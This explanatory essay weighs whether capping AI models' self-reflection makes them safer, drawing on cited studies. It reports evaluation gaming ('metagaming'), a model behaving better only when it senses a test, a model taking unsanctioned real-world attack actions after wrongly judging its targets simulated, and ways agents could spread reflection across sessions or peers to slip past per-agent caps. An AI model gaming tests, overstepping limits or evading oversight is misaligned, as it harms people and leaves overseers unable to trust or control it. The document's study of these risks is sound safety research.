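| A high score will block the model's release | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

The first row looks like a success, but OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model stopped metagaming or only stopped writing it down. Limiting reasoning length probably wouldn't have helped much, because in the log scenario, metagaming rose steadily during the earlier training while the number of reasoning tokens stayed about the same.

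Anthropic has come closer to testing a targeted cap. In audits of one Claude model, the company suppressed an internal representation of being in a test. The model then mentioned tests less often, and its misaligned behaviour increased moderately. It had apparently behaved better because it was aware of being tested. A cap on such thoughts might therefore make test results a better guide to the model's ordinary behaviour without improving that behaviour.

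An accident in July 2026 also bears on the first premise. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation.

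A ban on wondering whether a situation is real would have removed that excuse, but it might not have prevented the attacks. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. A cap on reflection doesn't obviously fix a failure to act on a correct judgement.

### Reasoning that makes models safer

The main objection to the first premise is that reflection also prevents dangerous conduct. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way of training models to reason about safety rules before they answer:

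1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the relevant safety rules in its prompt, and collect chains of thought that refer to them.
3. Remove the rules from the prompts and train the model on the results, so that it learns to recall the rules unaided.
4. Reward it for good answers, as judged by a second model that can see the rules.

In OpenAI's example, a user sends an encoded request for help evading the police. The model o1 decodes it, notices that the user is trying to trick it, goes through the rules and refuses. In OpenAI's tests, o1 was better than GPT-4o both at refusing harmful requests and at not refusing harmless ones. OpenAI attributes some failures of earlier models to the need to respond instantly, and a very tight cap on reasoning would bring that constraint back.

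Applying a rule to a user's request is arguably object-level reasoning, while checking a draft reply against the rule is meta-level. Deliberative alignment allows both, and OpenAI's results don't separate their effects. A cap that forbade only the checking might keep much of the method's benefit, but nobody has tried it.

Later work supports the method with reservations. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained small models on the safety reasoning of stronger ones. The small models learned to reason about the rules but kept some unsafe habits from before the training. When a model gave an unsafe answer, most of its other attempts at the same prompt were often safe. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore drew eight answers and chose the one whose internal state least resembled the original model's. This reduced the success rate of attacks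 by an average of 28% to 35%, depending on the benchmark.

General reasoning skill isn't enough to make a model safe. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), two models with strong results on standard reasoning tests did significantly worse on safety tasks than a model trained to reason about safety. Safety training can also fail when a model has to infer a harmful aim. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-tuned versions of a small reasoning model. Both responded safely every time the harmful aim was stated in one place, but when they had to piece it together from fragments, 18% of one version's responses and 45% of the other's were unsafe.

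Longer reasoning can weaken a model's refusals. In *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave models harmful requests with reasoning switched off and with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning. The models refused nearly all plain requests in both settings. But with one kind of disguised request, Qwen3-8B refused 92% without reasoning and 57% with it. Wu and colleagues think that long reasoning draws the model's attention away from the original request. This is good evidence for a cap on length in that model, although reasoning had a smaller effect with other disguises.

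*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) comes close to directly comparing less reflection with better reflection. Training two small models to reason had made them more harmful, mainly through responses that used extended thinking. In 67% of the harmful responses that used extended thinking, the model explicitly mentioned a safety or ethical concern in its thinking but went ahead anyway. The researchers then added a training penalty meant to preserve safe behaviour.

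| Model | Responses with extended thinking | Harmful share of those | Harmful thinking responses, as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, before | 46% | 42% | 19% |
| 3 billion parameters, after | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 7 billion parameters, before | 60% | 39% | 23% |
| 7 billion parameters, after | 18% | 42% | 8% |

In the larger model, the penalty worked like a cap. The model rarely used extended thinking afterward, but when it did, it was as harmful as before. The smaller model used extended thinking every time, and that thinking became much safer. Both models produced fewer harmful responses of this kind, so a weak form of the first premise, that less thinking can mean less harm, holds for some models. But less thinking isn't the only way to reduce harm, and an owner who relies on it has to worry about the remaining 18%.

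### What existing controls limit

None of the controls now in use counts meta levels.

| Control | What it limits | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Round counter | Turns of a loop or of a team's exchange | Whoever runs the software, from its log |
| Reasoning budget | Tokens of reasoning, sometimes only as a target | The provider, and customers who trust its token counts |
| Effort setting | No definite quantity | Nobody, since it sets no amount that a model could exceed |
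| Fixed top level | Which parts of itself an agent may change | Anyone who can inspect the code and confirm that the agent runs it |

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) released software that runs teams of agents and can stop a run after a set number of rounds or a time limit. An agent may keep calling tools until it ends its own turn, so it can draft, test and rethink its work many times in a single round.

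To limit self-reflection directly, a designer would first have to recognise it. OpenAI found that o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" during training for whatever might be grading it. The researchers needed extensive manual review to spot these terms, and the same word could change its meaning as training went on. A filter for thoughts about tests would have to keep up with these changes, and it would still miss any thoughts that the model doesn't write down.

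*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the broadest assessment of whether anyone could enforce limits on models in use. It rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing such limits, and finds that 15 rest on technology already in commercial use. This supports the second premise when the company running the model cooperates and its users have modest skills, but none of the 20 is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

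Ansari also distinguishes limits inside a model, which someone can remove by retraining it, from limits on the platform around it, which can survive retraining. If the travel assistant has only learned to stop after two checks, retraining may undo the habit, but a counter in the booking company's software keeps working. Governments don't yet require either kind of limit. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but this threshold doesn't count the computation the model uses to answer.

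### Designs with a fixed top level

Some researchers would build the limit into the design. The agent's learning procedure stays fixed, while everything below it can become very capable. They hope this will make it easier to prove things about the agent, since the proof needn't cover changes to that procedure. Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, had a stricter category, the "known-algorithm non-self-improving" agent, whose designers understand the algorithm it runs.

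Current language models meet only half of that description. A model doesn't ordinarily rewrite its own parameters while it works, and an auditor with access can confirm that they haven't changed. But training produced the parameters, and nobody can say in detail what algorithm they carry out.

Critics see a weak point in the approach, which is that designers who don't know the algorithm can't rule out that some part of it pursues aims of its own, including self-improvement. Proving what the system will eventually settle on doesn't help much, because an interesting learning system may take far too long to settle. Supporters can answer that a good guarantee would have to show that every part is too limited to pursue aims of its own. That is much harder to verify than whether a file has changed, and designers would still have to ask whether the agent would keep the limit if it could remove it.

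### Reflection spread over agents and sessions

The third premise has some support for a single agent, since a hard limit guarantees that a copy will stop and long attempts tend to vary more. But agents can divide the reflection among themselves. Suppose every travel assistant may check its plans but not its own checks. One assistant drafts and checks an itinerary, and a second reviews how well the first one checked it. The first assistant's checking counts as an ordinary task for the second, so both stay within their caps even though together they reach a depth of two.

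Memory has the same effect. On Tuesday the assistant checks a plan and saves a note of the result to a file. On Wednesday it reads a month of these notes as ordinary data and concludes that its checks miss closing days. On Thursday it could review Wednesday's conclusion in the same way. To enforce the cap, the owner would have to track what each note is about across every session and every agent that can read the file, which no control in the table above does.

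Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether teams behave like the individuals in them. They compared a single Claude agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. These goals conflict. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them, and treating only those 27 would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

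With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The difference was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. An owner who had tested only single agents could not have predicted either result, and a cap on each agent wouldn't change that.

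Teams did worse largely because each programmer kept to its own part and nobody took responsibility for the whole program. Compared with single agents, the teams tested the complete program less often, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. These three differences accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but they explained the gap for the news recommender less well.

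Mutual critique did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each programmer a reviewer, having the programmers review one another, and having the manager review everything. They also tried telling the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Making one programmer responsible for the whole system's safety, with the authority to change any part of it, worked better. The most reliable arrangement combined this role with a written safety specification from the manager. It made the teams about as safe as the single agents on both tasks, except with Opus 4.6 on the news recommender.

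These results cover only Claude models, and no team had a cap on its members' reflection. Still, they are evidence against treating the number of rounds of criticism as the thing to control. Adding reviewers increased checking without making the teams reliably safer, while giving one agent a clear duty to check made a large difference. A cap strict enough to stop that agent from questioning the team's work could bring the gap back.

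After incidents with a model that works for long periods, OpenAI paused the model's internal use and rebuilt the safeguards to monitor whole sequences of actions, because actions that look acceptable one by one can add up to an unacceptable outcome. A cap that applies separately to each step or session can likewise miss problems that build up across them.

### What a cap costs

The best support for the fourth premise is that much of what models write after their first candidate answer achieves little. A cap that removed only this text would do little harm, but real caps are less selective, as the fixed limits in the early-stopping studies showed.

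Wu and colleagues measured accuracy at three limits. The first two rows are for competition mathematics and the last is for logic questions.

| Model | No reasoning | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 31.7% | 40.0% | 49.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.3% | 57.5% | 61.7% |
| GLM-4.6, logic | 98.2% | 99.7% | 100% |

Limiting the length of reasoning hurts performance a lot on hard mathematics and hardly at all on questions that the model can answer anyway. How much a cap on meta levels would hurt performance is unknown. The harm could be smaller, since a model might still reason at length about the task.

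The alternatives also have drawbacks. Pathmanathan and Huang's method of choosing among eight answers lowered scores on two general tests by 8% and 11%. Training on a weak model's safety reasoning reduced the general performance of a 14-billion-parameter model by 48% to 57%.

Wu and colleagues also repeated the mathematics problems with each one wrapped in a distracting scenario. Qwen3-14B's score fell by only three points without reasoning, compared with 16 when it could use 4,096 tokens. They take this as a sign that deeper reasoning makes models fragile, and on that measure the capped model is steadier. But even with the distraction, the model solved 32.9% of the problems with 4,096 tokens and 28.8% with none. The cap reduced the difference between the two conditions mostly by lowering the model's score on the problems without distractions.
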